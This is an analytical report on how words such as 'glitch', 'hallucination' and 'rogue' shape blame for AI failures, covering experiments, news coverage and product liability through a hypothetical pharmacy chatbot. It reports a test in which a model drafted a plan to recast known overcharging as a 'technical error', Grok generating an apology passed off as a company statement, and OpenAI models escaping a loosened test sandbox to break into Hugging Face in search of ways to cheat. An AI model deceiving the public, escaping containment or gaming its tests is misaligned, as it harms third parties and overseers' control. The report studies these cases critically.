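People can also blame a machine without seeing much of a mind in it. In research summarized in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame*, participants held a driver's AI assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though they insisted it was only a tool. They did not hold a navigation instrument without AI responsible. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment in which people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even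 when its autonomy had not affected the result.

Nguyen and colleagues asked their mock jurors how far the AI systems the jurors use every day can plan, control themselves and feel. The answers barely correlated with how much fault the jurors gave to the AI in the cases (0.12 and 0.11), though jurors might have thought differently about the particular systems in those cases. Still, these results give weaker support than Joo's to the idea that seeing a mind in a machine leads people to blame it. Critics often assume this link, along with the idea that human-like words lead people to see a mind in the first place.

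### Discrimination without a motive

Automation may protect a company from blame, whatever anyone calls the failure. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) ran eight studies of sexism in hiring. They based the scenario on a tool Amazon built to screen job applications, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated applicants unfairly, and others read that an algorithm had.

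People were less outraged by the algorithm, and less likely to hold the organization responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers argue that outrage depends on motive, and that people don't think of an algorithm as prejudiced. People also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. Knowing about the technology made little difference. Among more than 150 tech workers in Norway, those who reported knowing more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm.

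This is stronger evidence of a benefit to companies than anything in the studies of wording, but no reporter could remove that benefit by choosing a different word, because an algorithm had in fact rated the applicants. If Bigman and colleagues are right about motive, "glitch" might reduce outrage further, since it implies there was no intent. "Rogue" might increase outrage by suggesting that the machine had something like a motive, though people could then direct it at the machine.

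Information about who had made the algorithm had a clearer effect. People were more outraged when told that its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. This supports the critics' advice to name the firm and describe its conduct more than it supports a ban on particular words.

The finding may not extend far beyond discrimination. Motive matters a great deal when a manager rejects women, because the decision could reflect prejudice or an honest judgement. If a pharmacist misreads a dosing table, nobody would suspect her of wanting to poison the customer, so replacing her with a chatbot doesn't remove a suspected motive. If Marlow gets less blame for a chatbot's mistake than for a pharmacist's, the reason must be something other than motive.

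### What a company gains from a "technical error"

Researchers who study public relations have a theory about why a company would prefer the word "glitch". W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to predict how much a crisis will damage an organization's reputation and how the organization should respond. As Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, the public's judgement depends on whether the cause lay inside the organization and whether the organization could have controlled it. Coombs sorts crises into three groups:

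- **Victim crises**, such as a natural disaster or sabotage by an outsider, in which people hold the organization least responsible.
- **Accidents**, in which the organization's actions led to the harm but it did not intend the harm and had little control over it. These include technical-error accidents, in which equipment fails.
- **Preventable crises**, in which people made avoidable errors, or managers knowingly put others at risk. These draw the most blame.

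Coombs expects an organization to concede more when it looks more responsible. An excuse may be enough after an accident, but a preventable crisis calls for an apology and usually compensation. If Marlow called the overdose a "glitch", it would be claiming that the overdose was an accident. But Marlow knew about the 2 per cent error rate, which would make the overdose a preventable crisis. On this theory, the label would stop helping Marlow once a reporter found the test results, because people would then expect an apology and Marlow would have offered only an excuse.

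*Crisis-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models manage a company's reputation, contains a clear example of the tactic. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised an invented student-loan company after journalists published internal audits showing that the company had overcharged about 47,000 borrowers and had known for months. The model's plan was to "recast the overcharging as a contained technical error", and its draft statement blamed "a configuration error in a legacy system". The example can't show that the tactic works on the public, but it suggests that the tactic is familiar, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing produced it readily.

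Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested a harsher tactic, blaming the customers. They first showed 58 American consumers a news report that listed four possible culprits for a chatbot's failure: the firm using the chatbot, its developer, the chatbot itself and the customers. The consumers did not agree on who was responsible.

In the main experiment, 586 people read a news story that blamed an airline chatbot's failure on one of the same four. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed customers for misusing the chatbot, either coldly or with some sympathy. People rated the airline's reputation on a seven-point scale. After the cold reply, the average was 3.96 if the news story had also blamed customers, and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. After the sympathetic reply, it was about 4.3 in both cases.

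A cold denial therefore did worst when it contradicted the news. That fits Coombs's view that people resent a company that looks for a scapegoat. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues go further and conclude that a sympathetic denial can significantly reduce the damage to a firm's reputation. But every airline in the experiment denied responsibility, and none apologized or stayed silent, so the result shows only that a sympathetic denial does less damage than a cold one.

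The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of blaming the machine, because the averages above combine the stories that blamed the airline, the chatbot and the developer. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the comparison as the airline against everyone else. These figures don't show whether the airline did better when reporters blamed its chatbot than when they blamed the airline.

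Research on apologies suggests that a technical explanation need not be an excuse. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier work on robots that made mistakes. People kept more trust in a robot that accepted responsibility, with words such as "There was a failure in my speech module", than in one that blamed something outside itself. The first robot describes a technical fault but admits that the faulty part is its own. Marlow could do the same by saying that its chatbot had failed and that it should have had a pharmacist check the answers. "A technical issue affected some responses" leaves out whose fault it was. Participants in the apology study also distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company, so an apology that blames "the system" may not satisfy people who want to hear from the company.

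In practice, a technical excuse can fail to calm people and still direct some of their anger at the machine. Joo recounts that in 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre got a place in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Managers apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested. Some chanted "Algorithm sucks", but their signs read "We don't trust them". None of these experiments has compared "it was a technical error" with a plain admission that the company knew of the risk. That comparison would show whether the excuse backfires when the facts come out.

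### Whom people blame without a label

To tell whether a label moves blame away from the developer, it helps to know where people put the blame without one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven conversations in which a chatbot manipulated or misled its user, and asked who was responsible.

Whom people blamed depended on the kind of failure. When a chatbot pretended to be a licensed professional, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot produced a list of dubious academic references, 13 people blamed the model and 11 the company.

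That difference matters for the word "hallucination". Invented references are a standard example of what people call hallucination, and one participant used the word while looking at them. So people may already see this kind of failure as the model's own before any journalist describes it. Pretending to have a licence looks more like something a company arranged, and one participant thought the company had deliberately made the model behave that way. Another put a chatbot's strange behaviour down to a possible "technical issue" and hesitated to blame anyone, much as critics fear readers of a "glitch" story will. There were only 34 participants, many of them young, so the numbers are rough.

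Disclaimers had a similar effect on some participants. One said that a warning about possible errors put the company in "a grey area". A company can therefore weaken blame before anything goes wrong, without using any of the disputed words.

Shi and colleagues asked people to name someone responsible, which may have prompted them to think of the company. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, began more broadly by asking 28 people what they thought of language models in general, and half of them brought up something bad. Many of those complaints concerned the people who build or use the technology, or the conditions around it, more than anything the AI itself had done. Both studies suggest that people can think of the firm without a reporter's help, at least when they have time to reflect and nobody has given them another explanation.

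### Mock jurors

Jurors hear far more than a headline, and experiments with mock jurors come closest to showing how people would divide responsibility in court. Several of these experiments concern radiologists who use AI. In one, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. One group heard nothing about AI. Four other groups were told whether an AI had spotted the abnormality, and some of these groups were also told how often the AI made mistakes.

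According to Penn State, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist than when it had disagreed. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. In a follow-up reported in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double reading of the scan than after a single reading.

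These jurors judged only the doctor, so the results don't show how they would judge the AI's developer. They do show that an error rate can help or hurt a defense. A radiologist who overruled the AI can point out that it is often wrong. Marlow can't use its chatbot's error rate that way, because it let customers rely on the chatbot's answers with nobody there to overrule it.

The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could blame the AI itself. They did so most often in the two cases where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, blaming the AI in 40 per cent of verdicts about a leaked manuscript and 37 per cent of those about deleted business data. In the two cases where the deployer had not contributed, the figures were 16 and 10 per cent. The cases differed in other ways, but jurors clearly blamed the AI even when they had a firm to blame.

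The jurors' explanations varied widely. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and excused its deployer because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics fear this kind of reasoning, and here it occurred without any talk of a rogue AI. Another juror gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors also disagreed about who should take over the AI's share. Two jurors whose initial percentages matched for every party each had to reassign the AI's 15 points. One gave them all to the deployer, and the other divided them proportionally among the deployer, the user and the victim. A juror in a different case wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

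Small changes in these percentages can matter a great deal. Some American states bar victims from any compensation if they were at least half at fault. Nguyen and colleagues explained this rule and others like it to jurors, and showed them what their verdicts would mean in money. Only 10 of 258 changed a verdict enough to cross a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who heard only about rules without thresholds. But one juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49 while giving almthe same explanation as before. Under that rule, the change would give the victim about half of the money instead of none. If a word moved a juror by one or two points, the effect would be nearly impossible to detect in most of the experiments described here, but it could still decide a case that close.

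## How news reports and companies name AI failures

A strong effect of wording would matter little if journalists and companies seldom used these words. Researchers have searched tens of thousands of news sentences, and far more research papers, for language that makes AI sound human. A few have recorded whom reporters hold responsible when something goes wrong. These studies don't count "glitch", "hallucination" or "rogue" separately, so they measure the broader habit that critics object to rather than the use of these particular words.

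### Counting human-like descriptions

A list of suspect words would miss a lot, because almost any verb can make a machine sound like a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, rely on pronouns instead. English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". The researchers hide the mention of a system in a sentence and have a language model estimate how well each kind of pronoun would fill the gap:

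score = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

The sentence "The chatbot told her to take eight grams" would score ln 3, or about 1.1, if the language model gave "he" and "she" a combined probability of 30 per cent and "it" 10 per cent. A score of 0 would mean that the sentence suited a person and a thing equally well. Most sentences about technology score far below 0. The average in one random sample was −3.28, at which "it" is about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun.

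Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like technical systems were made to sound in the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers, posted between 2007 and 2023, and in 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news articles that cited some of those papers. The news described systems in more human-like terms than the abstracts did. Its most human-like sentences typically used verbs such as "say", "beat" and "fool". Human-like descriptions increased over the years in the abstracts, but showed no significant rise in the headlines. The news sample contained only about 3,000 mentions of technical systems, so the researchers could have missed a small rise.

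Anthropomorphic language has kept spreading in research writing. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a simpler version of the score, which counts an abstract if at least one sentence suits a person better than a thing. The share of such abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024.

Popular news, by contrast, gave AI human roles less often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, from the six months before the release and the six months after. They used software that labels the role each thing plays in a sentence, such as speaker, thinker or instrument. AI had a human role, usually thinking or speaking, in 3.22 per cent of the sentences that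 mentioned it before the release and in 2.33 per cent afterwards. Over a fifth of the earlier cases repeated a single cliché, about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

But coverage grew so fast that the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that general news readers became far more likely to see one, even though people who read only about AI became less likely to.

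Their appendix bears more closely on blame. Over the whole year, the software labelled AI 2,709 times as an instrument that somebody used and 385 times as the agent of an intentional act. Including cases where AI appeared as a creator or helper raises the total for active roles to only 1,192. News writers presented AI more often as something people use than as something that acts. This only partly answers critics, since "a man used AI to write the email" names a user but leaves out the firm that made the system. The articles also cover AI in general, not only its failures, and they predate today's agents, which can work for hours without help.

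None of these studies scored company statements. Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that journalists take much of their human-like language about AI from research papers and industry press releases, but they didn't trace the source of any sentence.

### What the counts leave out

*AnthroScore* gives a high score for human-like language to a sentence that begins "Large language models don't actually think", even though the sentence argues against such language. "A glitch in a pharmacy's chatbot led to an overdose" would probably get a low score, because "a glitch in it" is much more natural than "a glitch in him". A newspaper could lower its score by replacing "the chatbot told her" with "a glitch", but that wouldn't tell readers anything more about Marlow.

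People also disagree about what sounds human. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people sort 390 of their sentences by how human-like the wording was. The two agreed on 65 per cent of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 59.5 per cent of those from after it. The coder with a background in computer science often read phrases such as "machine learning" as established technical terms, while the social scientist thought they implied that the machine had a mind. Two of the researchers behind *AnthroScore* agreed much more closely, but only after two rounds of coding with a shared definition. Newspaper readers have no shared definition, so they may disagree about whether the same sentence suggests a mind.

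A count also can't show whether readers noticed a word, believed what it implied or blamed anyone differently because of it. A very common word can have no effect on blame, as the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests. A single widely read headline can also give a rare word a large effect.

### Whom the coverage holds responsible

A more direct method is to record whom articles hold responsible. *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) did this for 1,176 Austrian news items about automation, robots, algorithms and AI, published between 1991 and 2018. About 39 per cent of the items mentioned a risk, but only 14 per cent held anybody responsible for a problem or for solving it. Of the 296 claims about responsibility, 45 per cent concerned businesses, 23 per cent politics and 7 per cent individuals, such as users. Half of the claims about businesses came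 from business people, often speaking about their own organizations.

These figures suggest that reporters seldom blamed the wrong party and very often blamed nobody. Even among the items that mentioned a risk, 68 per cent held nobody responsible. But Brantner and Saurwein sorted the responsible parties into seven kinds of people and organizations, with no category for a machine. An article that blamed a faulty algorithm would presumably have counted as blaming nobody, so the study can't distinguish articles that assigned no blame from those that blamed the technology, which is what the critics complain about.

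In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, after it began to post hateful messages. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, examined how the international press explained the failure. According to Brantner and Saurwein, who summarize the results, reporters blamed the learning software or its exchanges with people, and they named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as often as they named Microsoft. The press had adopted the company's reasoning that it bore "no responsibility".

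This is evidence that coverage can follow a firm's account of its own failure, but it concerns only one incident, and Microsoft benefited mostly from blaming Twitter users. A reporter could have avoided every human-like verb and still written that those users had corrupted the chatbot, without mentioning that Microsoft had chosen to let strangers teach it.

*Reporting AI Errors?*, which summarizes research on news about algorithmic profiling in three European countries, reports that the coverage tended towards awe and fear and often compared the machine's errors with human ones. That comparison can be useful, but it can also reduce the story to whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, so that nobody asks who approved that machine for that job.

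Reporters sometimes write "glitch" because they have no better explanation. In *Oops?*, an essay on errors in complex systems, Ananny and Hudson (2025) recall the false evacuation alerts that reached phones across Los Angeles in January 2025. The New York Times attributed them to "an unknown technical glitch" that officials hadn't yet identified. Here "glitch" meant roughly that the cause was unknown, and nobody could fairly have named a culprit that day. Ananny and Hudson ask who has the power to diagnose an error. With AI, it is usually the firm. A reporter who calls Marlow on the morning after the overdose can't inspect the chatbot's records. If Marlow says "glitch", the reporter has no other diagnosis to print, and news coverage may have ended by the time one appears.

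### The apology that Grok generated

In early January 2026, news outlets around the world reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of women and underage girls without their consent. Several outlets then reported a response. Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologizing and CNBC's described it as fixing "lapses" in its safeguards, while a subheading in The Guardian attributed the fixes to xAI.

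*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how Reuters presented text from xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a statement in both its story and its headline, though the company had made no such announcement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok produced one, signed with its own name, that expressed regret for "a failure in safeguards" and promised that xAI was reviewing the matter. Before publishing, Reuters had asked xAI for comment and received only "legacy media lies", the company's stock reply to almost any question. Other outlets adapted the Reuters story, and Reuters later amended its story and headline.

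Grok had no way to investigate what had happened and no information about what xAI's staff were doing, so its text was not evidence of either. Ball quotes the writer Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines and called this kind of framing "a gift to tech companies" that would rather not answer for their products. In this case, readers were told that xAI had expressed regret and started repairs, although the company had told Reuters only that the press lies.

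It is harder to say whether the false apology made readers blame xAI less, because no survey compared people who saw it with people who saw the three-word reply. The apology included an admission that the safeguards had failed and that the images might have broken American law, which went far beyond what xAI itself had admitted. Some readers may have softened towards xAI because it seemed sorry, while others may have taken the text as a confession.

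Better vocabulary would not have prevented the mistake in The Guardian's subheading, which contained no human-like language about a machine. It named the firm and made it the subject of the verb, much as critics recommend. Changing "apologizes" to "generates an apology" would have corrected Newsweek's headline but not The Guardian's subheading. Both outlets could have avoided their errors by asking who had written the words. Ball suggests that journalists, including some at the outlet that published his article, were expecting a company statement and saw a text that looked like one.

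Treating a chatbot as a witness credited xAI with an apology it never made, but the same mistake can also hurt a chatbot's maker. In a copyright suit against Google, lawyers for two publishers wrote that Google's chatbot Gemini had "confirmed" that a particular novel was in its training material. Ball doubts that a model could know this. One of the law firms replied that the complaint also relied on long extracts that Gemini had reproduced word for word.

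### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had loosened their safeguards because it meant to run the test in isolation. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and test data. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

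An early NPR story, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, contains most of the competing descriptions. The headline uses the rogue label, but it also names OpenAI and presents the label as the company's excuse. The story then reports OpenAI as saying that two of its models "were responsible for the cyberattack". A few lines later, it says Hugging Face learned that "OpenAI was responsible". Both statements can be true, because the models caused the break-in and OpenAI was answerable for the models, but a hurried reader would have to work out that "responsible" had changed meaning.

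OpenAI's wording, as quoted by NPR, fits both patterns that critics describe. "Unprecedented cyber incident" names no actor, while the remark that the AI went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" attributes something like determination to the machine. But OpenAI also said that the models were its own and disclosed that it had told them to use "complex attack paths", a detail that became part of the case against it.

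The week before OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own. Hugging Face, the victim, didn't yet know whose agent it was, so it had no reason to protect whoever was responsible.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that this framing needlessly humanizes the software and eases the pressure on OpenAI. He pointed out that people decide to turn off a safeguard. In her Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli makes a similar complaint about journalists who borrow the companies' language. She recommends the artist Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue".

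Cools is right about the safeguards. OpenAI loosened them, decided that its isolation was good enough, and did not stop the models before they had broken into another company. His claim that the AI simply followed the instructions in its prompt is less convincing, because OpenAI had asked for attacks within a test and nobody had told the models to target an outside company.

Navaroli's comparison has a similar weakness. A young relative of hers got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child had learned on an earlier trip that the password was only a surname and a room number. Navaroli asks whether this agent had "escaped containment" and answers that it was a child who was good at spotting patterns and had "a ton of motivation". The story makes the hotel look careless, which is a fair point about OpenAI. But the child acted on her own initiative, so the comparison doesn't show that the models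 lacked initiative.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, defended the alarming description. He told NPR that, as far as anyone could tell, the system had carried out the hack by itself, with "the highest level of autonomy that we've seen" from a language model in such work. If he is right, a report that mentioned only OpenAI's poor containment would leave out the most important news. Other firms run similar tests and need to know that agents may look for targets nobody gave them. They would learn from the phrase "containment failure" that they need better containment, but not what agent behavior it has to stop.

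His account also used the most human-like language in the story, and it strongly criticized OpenAI. He compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room and leaving for the weekend. The student in this comparison has a mind and a plan, but most people who heard it would fault the teacher. People can describe an AI in human terms and blame those in charge of it in the same sentence.

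### Why the scrutiny of OpenAI settles little

The rogue label was very common that summer and autumn. Navaroli writes in Columbia Journalism Review that she had lost count of the stories about agents "going rogue". OpenAI still came under heavy scrutiny from reporters, outside experts and the state of California, which sued it in November. Even so, the label may give firms some protection.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody can compare this attack with an identical one that reporters described in plainer words. The label might have lowered readers' rating of OpenAI's blame from, say, 85 out of 100 to 75, or raised it from 75 to 85 by making the event more frightening. Either way, the company would have faced public anger and a lawsuit, so the two cases would look much the same from the outside.

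Other features of the case could explain the scrutiny. The victim was a well-known company with the skill to detect the intrusion and the standing to make it public. It was a new kind of attack, and OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind it. State lawyers also work from records and interviews, so their interest in OpenAI is weak evidence of how ordinary headline readers divided the blame.

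Comparing many incidents would not solve the problem by itself. Reporters tend to save "rogue" for dramatic events, which attract investigators whatever they are called. A researcher would therefore probably find that incidents described as "rogue" received more scrutiny than others, even if the word reduced blame every time. A better study would survey readers of outlets that described the same incident differently, soon after the coverage appeared, although those readers may have blamed OpenAI differently to begin with.

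### Style rules and replacement words

In September 2026 the Associated Press, whose style rules many newsrooms follow, warned journalists against describing AI as if it were human. The guidance, as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, reads, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The AP also asks reporters to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

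There is better evidence for the request for information than for the ban on mental verbs. In the German crash experiment, new facts affected readers more than a change of style did, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests the same.

A reporter could follow the guidance and still describe the July attack accurately: "OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test with loosened safeguards." The models are still the subject because they did break in, but the sentence doesn't attribute wishes to them. Readers also learn that the models were OpenAI's and that the company had decided to loosen the safeguards. The sentence would have been harder to write in the first week, before Hugging Face knew where the attack had come from.

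Other reformers want to change the vocabulary more thoroughly. In a February 2026 paper, "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'", Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender propose replacing "wishful mnemonics", names that credit a program with an ability its makers hope it has, with accurate ones. Bender and Inie make the case to a wider public in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press. They accept that the new phrases may feel awkward at first, but expect them to spread because people learn patterns of language from one another.

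Some people have suggested alternative wording. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that she describes models as "trained" and avoids saying that they "learn". She also searches her drafts for every use of "AI" as a noun. In response to the paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, Glessmer (2026), who writes about teaching, plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

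| Usual wording | Replacement | Suggested by | Does it point to a firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI "thinks" | The AI "generates" | Freire and colleagues | No |
| "Hallucination" | "Error" | Freire and colleagues | No |
| The model "struggles with" a task | The model's "performance is poor" | Cheng and colleagues | No |
| Models "learn" | Models are "trained" | Bryson, in Ball | Slightly, since somebody must train them |
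| AI "tools" | AI "products" | Glessmer | Yes, since somebody must sell them |

Most of these replacements have the same weakness as the technical substitutes that LaCroix and colleagues propose. They avoid implying that the AI has a mind, but they still don't name a company.

The experiment by Hou and colleagues included a stronger remedy, which was to mention the companies using the technology. The human-like text about recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain text called them algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". The evidence still favoured no difference between the two versions in how responsible readers held the developer or deployer. The articles named no company and described no accident, so the result doesn't show that naming Marlow in a report of the overdose would be useless, but it suggests that mentioning companies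 in general terms won't have much effect.

The same study tested whether people pick up the wording they read. Before and after reading the articles, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the researchers counted the human-like expressions they used. For articles about language models, the data strongly favoured no difference between those who had read human-like text and those who had read plain text, with a Bayes factor of about 18. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive. Bender and Inie are thinking of habits that form over years, and a session of about forty minutes can't rule those out. But so far there is little experimental evidence that plain language will spread from reader to reader.

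Freire and colleagues hope that careful vocabulary will become a "cornerstone" of ethical practice. They also acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed vary human-like wording directly, which makes its effect hard to estimate. Reporters still have good reason to replace "hallucination" with "error", which is more accurate, but the claim that careful vocabulary will lead to firms being held accountable needs separate evidence.

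Identifying the firm may not be enough to bring a response either. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. They found formal responses, meaning public acknowledgements from whoever had built or deployed the system, in 48 cases. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no responses. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents in which the developer or deployer was unknown. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI.

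The database depends on what journalists choose to cover and volunteers choose to submit, and its editors began to record responses only in 2023, so the true rate may be higher. Even so, the comparison counts somewhat against the view that accountability fails mainly because stories don't say who was behind the system. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that the victim's identity matters too, with organizations receiving fuller responses than individual users. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face to contain the attack and published an account of it, while xAI sent Reuters a three-word response after individual women and girls became the targets of Grok's images.

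## Product liability: malfunction, manufacturing defect and design defect

If Marlow's customer sued, her lawyers would probably rely partly on product liability, the area of tort law that deals with injuries from defective goods. In such a case, the word "malfunction" can help the injured person, which a press officer may not expect.

American product law often imposes strict liability, which lets an injured person win without proving that anyone was careless. In a 1963 California case about a power tool, quoted in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the purpose was to have the cost of injuries "borne by the manufacturers that put such products on the market" rather than by people who are powerless to protect themselves. A label suggesting that nobody chose the harm is a weak defense to such a claim, because the injured person doesn't have to prove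 that anyone chose it.

### Three kinds of defect

Product liability law varies from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes it in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, and Section 2 divides defects into three kinds. Courts have widely adopted these categories, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook for law students.

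| Kind of defect | The test | A bottle of painkillers | Marlow's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One bottle leaves the factory with double-strength tablets | A damaged copy of the model on one server gives wrong doses |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Every bottle has a cap that a toddler can open | Every copy answers dosing questions with no check against a dosing table |
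| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | The label omits the daily limit | Nothing on the screen tells customers that one dosing answer in fifty is wrong |

A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. An example is a bottle filled with the wrong tablets because a machine jammed. Design and warning claims are much closer to negligence because they depend on which risks were foreseeable and which precautions were reasonable.

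The basic rule in section 1, which Open Casebook quotes, covers any business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product. Marlow distributes its chatbot to customers for free, and Tessaly charges for the model it supplies. Either firm could therefore be a defendant.

The warning claim looks like the easiest one for the customer, because a line of text on the screen would have cost Marlow almost nothing. She would still have to persuade a jury that she would have read it and checked the packet. A warning also doesn't generally excuse a dangerous design when a safer one is practical. OpenAI has relied on its warnings in a real dispute over medical advice. According to *The Warning Label*, a newsletter article by scenarica, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI hadn't meant ChatGPT to replace a medical professional, and pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on it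 alone. Marlow would find it hard to make that argument, because it put its chatbot on a pharmacy's website to answer questions about medicines.

### What a malfunction proves

People often can't tell what went wrong with the thing that hurt them, especially if the accident destroyed it. Section 3 of the Restatement deals with this problem. A court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without anyone identifying the defect, if two conditions hold:

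1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because a product is defective.
2. In this case, it was not solely the result of something else.

If the brakes on a new car fail on the drive home from the dealer, the driver doesn't have to prove whether somebody fitted a part badly or an engineer chose the wrong part. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the rules, reports that case law in every American jurisdiction allows a plaintiff to prove a defect without showing which kind it was, and that some courts call this liability based on "malfunction".

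If Marlow announces that its chatbot malfunctioned, hoping to suggest bad luck, it has described the sort of event from which a court may infer a defect. The customer's lawyers could probably show the announcement to the jury, because American courts generally let one side use the other's own statements against it. The announcement wouldn't prove much by itself. Marlow's lawyers would argue, probably correctly, that the press office had used "malfunctioned" in its everyday sense.

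The customer has a fair argument under section 3, since a pharmacy's dosing assistant exists to give correct doses and this one gave her twice the limit. Marlow might reply that she had typed the name of a different medicine, which could be checked in the chat log. Or it might reply that nothing malfunctioned, because Tessaly's tests had found two wrong answers in a hundred and an error like hers was to be expected at that rate.

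Cooper and colleagues described this retreat from "it was a bug" to "it is performing as promised". It may work in public, but in court it gives the customer a different claim. If the chatbot gives people double doses when it is working normally, she can argue that the firms should have built it differently, without having to guess at a hidden fault. This claim is more expensive to bring, because she will need expert witnesses and, in many states, a better design to show the jury.

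### The cost of a dose check

Lawyers call the usual test for a design defect the risk-utility test. It compares the product as sold with a safer version, and asks whether the improvement would have been worth its cost. In its simplest form, leaving out a safeguard is unreasonable if:

cost of the safeguard < injuries it would prevent × average harm per injury

Suppose Marlow's chatbot answers 200,000 dosing questions a year and gets 4,000 of them (2 per cent) wrong. Most of these errors hurt nobody, because the mistake is small or the customer reads the packet. One in 400 puts somebody in hospital, or ten people a year. At an average of $60,000 each for medical bills, lost wages and suffering, the expected harm is $600,000 a year.

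The customer's expert proposes a small program that compares each dose with a standard table and sends any mismatch to a pharmacist. It would cost $90,000 a year to license and maintain. It would catch 80 per cent of the wrong answers (3,200) and mistakenly stop 1 per cent of the right ones (1,960). If the pharmacist's time costs $10 per answer, reviewing all 5,160 adds $51,600, for a total of $141,600. Assuming the program catches dangerous errors as often as harmless ones, it would prevent eight of the ten injuries, or $480,000 of harm. That is more than three times the cost, so the chatbot looks defective without the program.

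The result would be different if she argued that a pharmacist should have read every answer. Reviewing 200,000 answers at $10 each would cost $2 million, and even catching 95 per cent of the errors would prevent only $570,000 of harm. A newspaper could fairly report that no pharmacist checked the answers, but on these figures the lack of that check wasn't the unreasonable omission.

The arithmetic depends heavily on how often a wrong answer hurts someone, which nobody is likely to know. If one wrong answer in about 1,360 hurt someone, rather than one in 400, the dose check would cost as much as the harm it prevented. Each side would hire an expert to argue about this rate. Jurors also weigh things that are hard to price, such as customers who give up while waiting for a pharmacist, and few jurors will work through a formula.

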